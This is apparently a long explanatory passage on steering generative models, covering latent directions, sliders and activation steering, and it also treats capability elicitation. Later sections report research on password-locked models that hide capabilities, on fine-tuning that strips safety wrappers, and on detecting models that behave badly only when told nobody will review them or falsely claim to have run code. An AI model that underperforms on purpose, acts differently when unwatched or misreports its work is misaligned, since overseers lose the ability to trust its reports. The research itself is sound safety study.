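A person then has to look at what each direction does and name it. In the face model, the first direction mostly changed apparent gender, while the second mixed gender with head rotation. Härkönen and colleagues could often separate such mixtures by applying a direction to only some of the network's layers. When they restricted the second direction to the first three layers, it rotated the head with little other change. They also found controls for hair colour, the height of the hair above the forehead and, in other models, the time of day and the lushness of the foliage. The first 100 of the 512 directions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the codes, and the rest made only small adjustments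 to a face.

### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

It is less obvious where to look for such directions in a diffusion model. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists several candidates, including the text encoder's vectors, the compressed image, and the network's internal values, which change at every denoising step. The starting noise seems the closest match to a GAN's latent code, but editing it directly tends to distort the picture. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2022) concluded that the latent variables of ordinary diffusion models lack semantic meaning. They built a diffusion model with an additional vector for the picture's content, which a user can edit with simple arithmetic. This does not help someone who has downloaded an existing model, because a model must be trained with the additional vector from the start.

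In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) found a usable latent space, which they named h-space, in pretrained diffusion models. It lies at the bottleneck of the U-Net, the narrowest point between its shrinking and enlarging halves. The values there carry much of the picture's high-level content, and adding a shift Δh to them can make a face smile or turn a church into a factory.

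To see how the shift enters the picture, it helps to split a denoising step into two parts. At each step, the network's output yields an estimate P of the finished picture, and a second term D that points back towards the current noisy picture. The next, slightly cleaner picture is a weighted sum of the two. Kwon and colleagues apply the shift only to the first:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ P(xₜ, hₜ + Δhₜ) + D(xₜ, hₜ)

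Here xₜ is the noisy picture at step t (these models work on pixels), hₜ is the set of bottleneck values, and aₜ₋₁ comes from the noise schedule. They proved that shifting the predicted noise by the same amount in both terms has almost no effect, because the two changes cancel out. Since a diffusion model settles the overall content early and the details late, they edit only during the early steps, then denoise normally, and add some fresh noise near the end to improve quality. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on this three-stage process.

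A small extra network produces the shift. Kwon and colleagues trained it using CLIP to reward shifts that change the picture the way "smiling face" differs from "face". Training took 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three consumer graphics cards, and left the diffusion model unchanged. In a study with 80 participants, they compared the results with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. Participants preferred the bottleneck edits 95 percent of the time for common facial attributes, but only 63 percent of the time for edits that took faces outside the training data, such as turning them into Pixar characters.

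Kwon and colleagues also reported that the same shift has the same effect on different pictures, that doubling it roughly doubles the change, and that several shifts can be added together. These properties made GAN directions useful, and other researchers have confirmed some of them. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) applied PCA to bottleneck values, as GANSpace had done for GANs, and obtained directions for pose, smile, gender and age. Random directions of the same size hardly changed the picture. Haas and colleagues also found that an edit still works, though more weakly, when the shift goes into both terms of the formula, which lets the network run once per step instead of twice.

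The bottleneck holds only part of the information about an image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck values of two generated portraits, features such as gender switched between them but the backgrounds did not, because a U-Net also has connections that bypass the bottleneck and carry finer detail. The bottleneck values also change during denoising. *SCALEX* (2025) describes them as noisy and highly dependent on the step, although directions trained for a particular edit can remain consistent. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), a study of painters' styles, the bottleneck values for different artists formed separate clusters at every step tested.

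A more serious limitation for users today is that the method depends on a U-Net. The transformers that have largely replaced U-Nets keep their internal vectors the same size throughout, so they have no such bottleneck.

### Moving the text vectors

A user can steer a text-to-image model of either design by changing the prompt's vectors. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes a method called Prompt Sliders, which learns a vector for a concept much as textual inversion learns one for a subject. The user then increases or decreases that vector's contribution to the prompt.

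The strength setting is hard to interpret. For 700 pairs of concepts, *ELROND* (2026) moved the text vectors in a straight line from one concept to the other and tracked the resulting pictures with CLIP. The pictures changed smoothly, but their positions in CLIP's space followed strongly curved paths, so equal steps in the diffusion model were unequal in CLIP's space. Many steering methods use CLIP to choose directions or measure success. This result suggests that two directions that are independent in CLIP's space may not be independent inside the image model.

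### Sliders made from weights

A user can also look for directions in the model's weights rather than in its internal vectors. A LoRA adapter is one such direction, and the user can adjust its strength. An adapter trained on the difference between two opposites works as a slider between them.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train such adapters from a few prompts, without any pictures. For an age slider, the prompts might be "person", "old person" and "young person", with the vectors c, c₊ and c₋. In the notation used earlier, training adjusts the adapter until the model's noise prediction for "person" matches

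f(zₜ, t, c; θ) + η [ f(zₜ, t, c₊; θ) − f(zₜ, t, c₋; θ) ]

The first term is the original model's prediction for "person". The bracket is the difference between its predictions for old and young people, and η sets how much of this difference to add. Afterwards, a positive factor on the adapter makes people older and a negative one makes them younger, even if the prompt doesn't mention age.

Because the model may also associate "old person" with a particular gender or race, the slider can change these along with age. To prevent this, the team repeats the pair of prompts with a list of attributes to preserve, such as different races, and adds up the differences. These differences have little in common except age. In a test on 2,500 pictures, this reduced the share of edits that changed the person's race or gender from 0.36 to 0.10. The adapter's low rank also helped. Without it, the share was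 0.19, and backgrounds and clothing changed more.

The team compared its sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture by changing the prompt while reusing parts of the original calculation. It measured how much better the edited picture matched the intended description and how much the whole picture differed from the original (lower is better). For age, the slider improved the match by 3.93 with a difference of 0.06, compared with 1.10 and 0.15 for Prompt-to-Prompt. For making objects rusty, the slider improved the match about as much as Prompt-to-Prompt (7.60 and 7.67) but changed the picture much less overall (0.09 and 0.25).

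Some changes, such as adjusting the exact shape of an eyebrow, are hard to put into words, so the user supplies a few before-and-after pairs of pictures instead. Training fits the adapter to one picture in each pair when its factor is negative and to the other when the factor is positive. To copy controls from StyleGAN into Stable Diffusion, the team generated pairs of faces that differed in, for example, the gap between the eyes, and trained a slider on them.

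Another slider reduced distortion in hands, which image models at the time were known to draw badly. Its prompts favoured realistic hands with five fingers and discouraged distorted ones. Raters judged the hands distorted in 62 percent of 150 Stable Diffusion XL pictures made without the slider, and in 22 percent of 150 made with it from the same prompts and starting noise. The team also combined up to 50 sliders in one picture, though the evidence that this preserved quality consists mainly of examples.

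Concept Sliders require the user to name or show the attribute. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the sliders from the model's own output. The user gives one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and the software generates about 5,000 pictures for it with different starting noise. It converts the pictures into CLIP vectors and uses PCA to find the main ways they differ. It then trains one adapter for each of these directions, so that turning up the adapter moves a picture's CLIP vector in that direction. Finding 64 directions took less than two hours on a single A100.

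The team tested the method mainly on a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only four steps and tends to produce similar-looking pictures. They applied three randomly chosen sliders to each picture and asked people to compare sets of results with the model's normal output. People found the slider pictures more diverse in 72 percent of comparisons and more useful in 66 percent. Having a language model write more varied prompts is an easier way to get some of this gain, and against those pictures the sliders' share fell to 62.5 percent on both questions. The team also looked for artistic styles, using the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist". Combinations of 64 sliders matched the range of 4,388 artists' styles that users had catalogued by hand more closely than 64 Concept Sliders with styles chosen in advance.

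SliderSpace relies on CLIP to decide which directions are distinct, so the warning from *ELROND* applies to it. But it does not need a bottleneck, and the team shows that it also works on FLUX Schnell, a transformer model. Hand-chosen sliders also work on transformers. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes one small adapter, trained on very little data, that turns the lights in a scene on when its factor has one sign and off when it has the other.

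### A latent space of models

The methods so far start from one model and look for useful changes to it. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces weights2weights, which started from more than 60,000 models. The researchers fine-tuned each one on a different person, using the kind of adapter that users make for their own subjects. Each adapter is a long list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. PCA on these points gave the main directions in which the adapters differ from person to person.

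Moving along a direction in this space edits the model instead of a picture. If a user changes a facial attribute this way, the person has the new attribute in every picture the edited model produces. A new point in the space gives a model of a person who was not among the 60,000. The researchers call the space a "meta-latent space" because each point is a model, whereas each point in a GAN's latent space is an image. They found similar spaces for dog breeds and types of car.

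The space also makes personalisation easier, because a model can learn a new subject from one photograph. DreamBooth needs several, since many different weight changes fit a single photograph and most of them do not capture the person. Weights2weights limits the search to changes within the space, which resemble those that worked for other people.

Building the space is the expensive part. If each of 60,000 models took five minutes to train on an A100, as DreamBooth did for one subject, training them all would take 5,000 hours on one card. At the rental price quoted earlier, that would cost about $5,450, which is a lot for a hobbyist but little for a company. Someone who obtains the finished directions does not have to pay for this training again.

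### Activation steering in language models

Users can steer language models with the same arithmetic. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector and modifies it through a stack of layers. The intermediate vectors are called activations. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to them as the model generates text.

Suppose a user wants a model to write in a warmer tone. They collect pairs of sentences with the same content, such as "Submit the form by Friday" and "Could you send me the form by Friday? Thanks so much!" They run both sets through the model, record the activations at one of the middle layers, and average them separately for the warm and the formal sentences. The difference between the averages is the steering vector v. When the model later writes a reply, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with

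h′ = h + αv

at each new piece of text. A positive α makes the reply warmer, and a negative one makes it more formal. The user needs no training run, only enough examples for differences in topic and length to average out. If the warm sentences are always longer, the vector will probably make the replies longer too.

As with images, the user can also store the change in the weights. Gandikota and colleagues note in *Concept Sliders* that Zou, Phan and colleagues used contrasting examples in 2023 to train LoRA adapters that control concepts in language models.

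For something as simple as tone, a prompt that asks for warmth is often enough. But steering lets the user adjust the strength continuously, and it takes up no room in the prompt.

### Where steering fails

The most common problem is entanglement, in which an edit changes more than the user intended. Shen and colleagues measured it using the product of each pair of directions, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Pose and smile were almost independent of everything else. The product was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. Making a face older therefore tended to make it more masculine and to add glasses. These associations came from the GAN's training photographs, in which older men wore glasses more often.

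Users can correct for this by subtracting the overlap. If n is the direction for age and m is the direction for eyeglasses, the corrected direction is n − (n·m)m. In the two-number example, let m = (1, 0). The earlier edit moved the code from (1, −2) to (1.9, −0.8), which also raised the glasses score from 1.0 to 1.9. The overlap n·m is 0.6, so the corrected direction is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). With α = 1.5, the new code is (1, −0.8). The glasses score stays at 1.0, but the age score rises only to −0.04, just short of the boundary, so the user needs a larger α to get the same ageing effect.

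The correction assumes that each attribute has its own direction. A later paper, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), notes that it cannot separate attributes that share the same subspace. A similar problem had already appeared with StyleGAN's second code, where the age direction included glasses but was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, which left almost nothing to subtract.

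Large values of α cause a different problem because they move the code into regions where the model has had practically no training. In a GAN with 512-number codes, fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary, and Shen and colleagues found that edits beyond this distance no longer showed the same person. The safe range varies between directions. In GANSpace, most of the first ten or so directions worked up to 2 standard deviations either way before the pictures became unrealistic, while one for the roundness of the face worked up to 20. Concept Sliders can go further if the software leaves the slider off for the first denoising steps, when the model lays out the picture. This preserves the composition but weakens the edit.

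Some directions also fail to carry over from one picture to another. Härkönen and colleagues found that a direction for wrinkles aged adults but had no significant effect on children, and that a direction for make-up had little effect on male faces. In BigGAN, a direction that made pictures bluer produced winter in some kinds of scene and night in others. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes bottleneck directions that apply only to the picture they came from. Directions from different pictures overlapped considerably, so the researchers could average them into general ones, but these did not always suit individual pictures.

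Directions are even less portable between models. Two models can draw equally good faces but represent them internally in completely different ways, so a vector for age in one is usually meaningless in the other. Concept Sliders therefore could not copy StyleGAN's directions and had to train new sliders on pictures that StyleGAN had made. A slider for one base model may still work on variants of it, as other adapters do.

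### Why most of these methods need the weights

A commercial API accepts prompts and pictures and returns finished outputs. Bottleneck edits and activation steering require reading and changing the model's internal values during a calculation, which only someone who controls the software running the model can do. Concept Sliders, SliderSpace and weights2weights change the weights themselves. Even learning a vector for the prompt requires access to the weights because, as in textual inversion, the software has to trace the error back through the network.

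GANs are a partial exception because the latent code is their input. If a service let customers submit their own codes, they could collect enough images to fit an InterFaceGAN boundary and apply the resulting direction without having the weights. The closest equivalent for today's closed models is a slider that the company provides. The company chooses which attributes customers can change and how far, while someone with the weights can look for any direction and set α to any value.

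## Do these methods add capabilities or reach ones the model already has?

A slider that dims the light in a picture uses an ability the base model already has, because the training data included many dim rooms, but an adapter that draws a particular dog has to add information that wasn't in that data. An ability already in the weights is in every copy from the day of release, and a user may need only a handful of examples to bring it out. If the ability is missing, the user first has to find the information the model lacks.

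Users can do three different things with these methods. They can reach a capability that the model already had but that ordinary prompts did not bring out. They can recombine concepts the model learned separately, producing a combination that its training data did not contain. They can also add information the model lacked by supplying photographs or texts that contain it.

### What would tell the cases apart

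*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical inputs for a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt is one that does not supply what the model is missing. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not. Elicitation means getting a model to exhibit a capability it already possesses.

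Under this definition, failing to elicit a capability with prompts is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because an untried prompt might work. Determining whether a method added the capability or reached one the model already had therefore requires other evidence.

| Case | What the base model has | Changing internal values without training | Further training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | The whole capability | Can succeed | Often very little |
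| Recombining | The parts, but no examples of them together | Can succeed once the model represents the parts separately | Little or none |
| Adding | At most related knowledge | Fails, unless the change itself carries the missing information | Grows with the amount of missing information |

Needing only a few training examples is weaker evidence that an image model already had a capability than it is for a language model, because a single photograph can contain a lot of new information. An internal change that works without any training is better evidence, because the capability must then come mostly from the model's existing weights.

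### Small blue circles

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for this kind of evidence in diffusion models small enough to train in about 20 minutes. Their pictures were 32 pixels on a side and showed one circle, large or small and red or blue. They trained the models on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. The prompts gave colour and size as numbers instead of words. A separate classifier judged whether each generated picture had the right colour and size.

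Early in training, a model asked for a small blue circle drew something close to a class it had seen. It tended to get whichever of colour and size contrasted more strongly right and the other wrong. The team plotted accuracy on colour against accuracy on size during training. The path first led towards a familiar class, then turned sharply towards small and blue. They suspected that at the turn the model could already vary colour and size independently, though it still drew the wrong pictures.

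To test this, they saved the models at intervals during training and tried three ways of asking each saved version for a small blue circle. One was the ordinary prompt. Another, which they call overprompting, exaggerates the input. Where the ordinary prompt specified a muted blue, with red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), they went as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The third was a latent intervention, which changes the internal vector h that the model computes from the prompt:

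h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

Here h_blue and h_large are the components of h along the model's own directions for "blue" and "large", and α and β set how much of each to add or remove. This is the same arithmetic as steering, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

The team repeated the experiment with five models that started from different random weights. With ordinary prompts, some drew small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. With the latent intervention or overprompting, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps, but neither method worked before then.

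The comparison somewhat favours the interventions. Park and colleagues tried four values each for α and β and reported the best of five colour settings for overprompting, whereas an ordinary prompt is a single attempt. Extra attempts make a lucky success more likely, but they do not easily explain why the same settings failed until about the same point in every run and then worked.

In another experiment, the team examined what the models were still learning after that point. They took earlier versions of the model and replaced the component that converts prompts into internal vectors with the one from the end of training. In some runs, the swap let the model draw small blue circles from about the point in training when the interventions began to work. This suggests that the model could already draw them but had not yet learned to connect the prompt to that ability. In other runs the swap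 did not help, so this explanation does not cover every case.

Incomplete captions can widen the gap. In a variation with shapes and colours, the team removed the colour from half of the prompts for red triangles and later asked for a blue triangle. Overprompting reached 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. The team compares this failure with that of a large image generator, which drew a red strawberry when they asked for a yellow one.

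### Competence and performance

Park and colleagues describe their result using a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. A bilingual person who normally speaks one language is competent in both, but a listener may never hear the other. Similarly, a model at 7,000 steps was competent to draw small blue circles, although someone testing it with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it was not.

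They tested the idea on CelebA, a set of labelled celebrity photographs. They trained a model on three of the four combinations of gender and hat, leaving out women with hats. Ordinary prompts did not produce women with hats even after two million training steps, but latent interventions began to succeed at around 500,000. In a second test, with smiling instead of hats, the path again turned sharply, but the model did not fully learn to produce smiling women within two million steps. That result supports the account of how the model learns more than it supports the claim that the model has a finished but hidden ability.

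From these experiments, the team hypothesises that generative models in general learn hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently during training, and that ordinary prompts may not bring them out. The evidence comes mostly from coloured shapes, and the photographs were only 64 pixels on a side. The concepts were also few and separately labelled, whereas many real concepts depend on each other or describe relations, such as one thing riding another. The team's only evidence from a full-sized model is a demonstration that overprompting can help Stable Diffusion 1.4 combine concepts. They say the hypothesis needs further study on real data.

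Later work on language models gives more support to the claim that abilities appear "suddenly" than to the claim that they appear "consistently". Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models of the same size can succeed or fail at a task depending on their random starting weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked this during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten random starts for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Some abilities appeared abruptly but at random, when the model learned an attention pattern that the task relied on.

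Some of this randomness might affect only the model's performance. In Park and colleagues' experiment, ordinary prompts also gave varying results, and only the interventions worked in every run. But an attention pattern is part of the model's internal workings, so a model that has not learned one it needs probably lacks the competence as well.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a language model

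If a model already has a capability, fine-tuning should leave most of its internal workings unchanged. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested this on controlled tasks where they could trace what the network had learned. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which made a capability seem to have changed or disappeared. When they trained the model further on a task that needed the hidden capability, the model began using that capability again after only a few steps.

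They warn that a user can accidentally remove a safety wrapper in this way by training the model on something that seems unrelated. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, also cites evidence that fine-tuning improves capabilities mainly by strengthening mechanisms the network already has.

A single training run can reach facts the model already has and add new ones. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned language models to give the correct identifier for each term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical catalogue. For some terms, the model already held the identifier but did not reliably produce it as its most probable answer. This latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how fast the model learned a fact. The researchers suggest, partly speculatively, that training shifts probability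 towards an answer the model already partly favours instead of creating the link between term and identifier from scratch.

### Recovering capabilities that researchers hid

It is hard to know whether fine-tuning an ordinary model has revealed an existing capability or taught it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding capabilities in a language model. They trained it to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without using the password. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters.

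The team tested programming problems, mathematics, explanations of faults in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. On the tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a complete solution.

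Training on demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had a different password. Someone who wants a hidden ability in one area may therefore not need examples from that area. However, training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. Training on examples written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced results better than that model's own but often far below what the password unlocked. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours the correct ones, recovered most of the ability in programming and fault-finding. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

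If fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper, as the findings of Jain and colleagues suggest, a lock made by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 18 million parameters, that were locked from the start. The models applied a chain of simple functions to a row of digits, and half of the 32 functions did nothing without the password. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards, but still only a small number of demonstrations. Hidden capabilities in ordinary models may be harder to recover, since the team had specifically trained its models to do these tasks well.

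### Measuring the information that training adds

One demonstration can be enough because it shows the model which of its existing abilities to use. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer the user wants. But one example could not teach arithmetic to a model that had never learned any.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this intuition into a measurement. They record the model's error on each training example just before it learns from that example, and compare it with the finished model's average error on new examples:

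EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L*)

EDL stands for excess description length, ℓᵢ is the error on example i, L* is the finished model's error, and the sum runs over one pass through the training data. All three are measured in bits. An error of 1 bit means the model gave the right answer a probability of one half, and an error of 3 bits means a probability of one eighth.

Suppose two models both start with an error of 3 bits and end at 0.5. On the first four examples, one has errors of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an EDL of 2.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 3 bits. The other has errors of 3, 3, 2.5 and 1.5, which gives 2.5 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 = 8 bits. Tests before and after training could not have distinguished them. But the second model had to take in more information from the examples, which suggests that it had less of that information to begin with.

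In elicitation, each additional example contributes less than the one before. In teaching, the contribution per example can rise at first, because the model must learn several pieces before it can use any of them. The two also differ in how much information a small adapter can absorb before it performs worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues put this limit at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching, and say the theoretical reason for these values is still unknown.

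Two control experiments support the interpretation. When the team shuffled the answers, the measure fell to almost zero, so it does not simply track training effort. When they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in another notation, training on the later task looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is strong evidence because the experimenters themselves changed what the model knew. However, the team only previews these results from a companion paper. The measure also depends on the training procedure, so evaluators can compare models only if they train them in the same way.

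### What users do add

No reasonable prompt makes a base model draw a private person who was not in its training data, so the user's photographs have to supply that person's appearance. The model still contributes most of the picture. Textual inversion changes no weights, so the original model could already draw every picture the method produces if given the right vector. The user adds only that vector, which picks out, for example, one dog from the many that the model can draw.

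DreamBooth can store more detail because it changes the model's weights, but it also relies on what the model had already learned, so it needs the class word "dog" to get a good likeness of a particular dog. When the user then asks for that dog on the moon, the model combines the new subject with a setting it could already generate.

Language models can also lack information because a developer filtered it out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats for this reason, but could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper with the answers. The document supplies the missing knowledge, as the French-English dictionary does. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether such a model would find the right documents on the web as well as a knowledgeable one would.

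Models can combine concepts they learned separately, which makes it harder to be sure that a capability is absent. Park and colleagues' models learned to draw small blue circles, although the training data contained none, because it did contain small circles in other colors and blue circles in other sizes. A developer that removes every example of a forbidden combination but keeps many examples of its parts therefore cannot assume that the model is unable to combine them. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can arise in practice from training data that looks harmless.

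### Does success after fine-tuning prove anything about the original model?

When a model misbehaves after an evaluator retrains it, the retraining may have taught it to misbehave. With unrestricted fine-tuning, that is often the case. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found that training too large a share of the parameters removed the difference between models that had a hidden behaviour and models that did not, because both learned it.

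To test whether a model already has a behaviour, one group of researchers trains only a small, randomly chosen share of its parameters and measures how close it gets to the result of training them all. A model that already has the behaviour should get closer than one that has to learn it. The researchers made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B, an open language model. One model in each pair behaved badly, for instance by ignoring a danger the user had mentioned, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review the answers. The other always behaved well. The researchers could not tell the two apart with ten prompting attacks, using 100 answers from each model per attack.

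The team then trained each model on 450 open examples of its pair's bad behaviour, without the instruction that triggered it. When they updated 5 percent of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. Other researchers had built seven models with hidden behaviours from an ordinary model. The method also distinguished these seven from the ordinary model, even though the training examples were related to the hidden behaviours rather than exact examples of them.

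It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the adapter's parameters trained, the model reached 64 percent of the full-training score for false claims about running code and zero for the other two behaviours. Comparisons between behaviours are less convincing than comparisons between matched models, because some behaviours may be harder to learn. In the earlier experiment, all five models, including the one with that hidden behaviour, struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished.

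This shows that fine-tuning can provide evidence about the original model if the evaluator restricts the training and has something to compare the result with. It is not yet a dependable test, because the evaluator must already have examples of the behaviour they are looking for, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the test raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. They also studied what models tend to do rather than what they can do, and a model that never insults users can still be capable of writing an insult.

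### What a test with prompts alone can establish

Anyone who has the weights can use every prompt that an evaluator can, and can also steer or retrain the model. A test that uses only prompts therefore gives a lower bound on what users can obtain, and that bound can be far too low. Without the password, Greenblatt and colleagues' programming model performed like one with a seventh of its parameters, and one demonstration often recovered most of the difference.

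Casper and colleagues call it "capability overhang" when simple modifications greatly improve on a model's advertised abilities, and they note that most developers of leading open-weight models report no tests of modified versions. For a decision about release, an evaluator needs to measure how much data, skill and computing it took to get an ability from the model. The evaluator does not have to settle whether the modification revealed the ability or taught it, because a user who gets it for a few dollars of training has it either way.

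Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of what a model can do, but the estimate is still a lower bound. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered much less capability when their demonstrations came from a weak model. An evaluator with poor examples could similarly underestimate what a better-equipped user would get from the same weights.

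## Who modifies released models, and what do they make?

Few people who use modified image models train their own. The hosting platform Civitai had about 3 million registered users in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Two months later, Wagner and Cetinic found 231,252 models in its public listings (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). Even if each model came from a different user, fewer than one user in twelve would have had a model on the site. About 96 percent of the uploads were adapters, and the other 9,948 were complete models.

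The remaining users combine models that others have trained, download them and write prompts, or pay someone to make what they want. These roles overlap. Researchers know much more about the people who upload models than about those who only download them, because uploading leaves a public record.

### The people who train models

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had made image models out of personal interest and shared them online. Fifteen were men, and seventeen had other full-time jobs. The group included a hair designer, a physiotherapist, several engineers and user-interface designers, and a few computer science students. Japanese anime characters were the most common subject, but others had made models for Afro hair textures, 1980s fashion, soccer memes and teaching materials.

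Some people began making models because existing ones could not draw what they wanted. One man asked Stable Diffusion XL for pictures of the hanbok, a traditional Korean costume, and got something unrelated or a Japanese kimono. He collected photographs of hanbok, labelled each one by hand and trained a model on them, which added information that the base model evidently lacked. Others followed trends on the platforms to find what an audience might like, and one would not release a model if something similar was already online. Five hoped that owning their models would help them build a career or earn an income.

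Much of the work is collecting pictures. The interviewees copied them from social media, bought them from cartoonists, took their own photographs, or generated them with other AI systems. They then removed unsuitable pictures, tried out possible base models, and retrained until their test prompts gave the results they wanted. Ten of them used ComfyUI, a program in which the user connects boxes on a screen, and the rest worked with code.

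Many creators combine models as well as training them. One interviewee said there were no "authentic" models on Civitai because nearly all were mixtures of earlier ones. A creator might merge a model that handles lighting well with another that produces fine detail. Civitai also lets users combine two uploaded models on the site, so they do not need powerful hardware.

Seventeen of the 19 creators relied heavily on other creators, mostly in groups on the chat service Discord. Members of these groups recommended base models, explained error messages and tested unfinished work. One man said that about 50 people checked his models for mistakes. A model's page can therefore list one name even when many people contributed.

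Two of the interviewees were freelancers who built models for paying clients. Users could also publicly post paid requests for such work on Civitai, and others competed to fulfil these "bounties".

### Responsibility and credit

All 19 interviewees agreed that models made for child abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause further harm after release. Twelve wanted platforms to ban models capable of serious harm. The other seven had reservations about strict rules, mainly because they could not promise that their own models were safe. They did not know everything that had gone into the base model, and they could not control what users would type or which other models users would add.

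One of the freelancers considered himself responsible for building a model safely, and users responsible for what they did with it after release. Another man had made a model for African-inspired art and later found pornographic images that someone had generated with it against his wishes. The creator of the soccer memes objected to a ban on models of real people because he thought it would treat harmless jokes as abuse. Another interviewee said that "ethics are boring" and that creators make sexually offensive models because audiences want them.

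The interviewees agreed more about credit. Nine worried that other creators would copy their ideas or draw attention away from their work. Some asked users to name them or add a particular watermark to the pictures. Their private groups also had rules about credit and could expel a member who copied someone else's model. In practice, such group rules protect creators better than they protect the people a model depicts. One interviewee said his group did not strictly enforce rules against explicit harms unless those harms affected its own members.

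Many also applied a looser standard to the artists whose work they used. They often trained on artwork without confirming that they had a licence, and considered the results original because each model drew on many sources. An exception was the hair designer, who went to a salon to buy photographs so that nobody could dispute his claim to the finished model.

Kang and colleagues showed the interviewees a proposed marker that would tell viewers which model generated a picture. Some creators saw it mainly as a logo that would bring them more users, while others feared that it would spoil the picture or reveal sources they preferred to keep private. A platform that relies on creators to disclose their models' sources should expect them to leave out any that might embarrass them.

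These interviews are better evidence of how creators reason than of how common each view is. The team noticed in pilot interviews that people tended to give socially acceptable answers about responsibility, and changed its questions to reduce this. People who train models for abuse are also unlikely to volunteer for a university study.

### Artists and photographers

The drawing assistant that Grimes and Harrison built from one artist's work was one of three tools. The artist, Adam Dryden, supplied the training pictures from his own archive. A second model produces separate objects with transparent backgrounds, which he can arrange in layers like a collage. To teach it his line style, the team generated simple geometric solids in 3D software and drew over them by hand. The third tool enlarges finished works, to as many as 3 billion pixels for murals, and fills in texture that resembles his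 brushwork.

Dryden's case avoids the main objections to training on art because he owned the pictures and took part in the project. The team trained the models on its own computers to keep his archive private and has not released the models. Grimes and Harrison argue that such tools could let artists with disabilities, or artists losing strength with age, continue to direct large works. That seems plausible, but they studied only one artist and did not measure whether the tools saved him effort.

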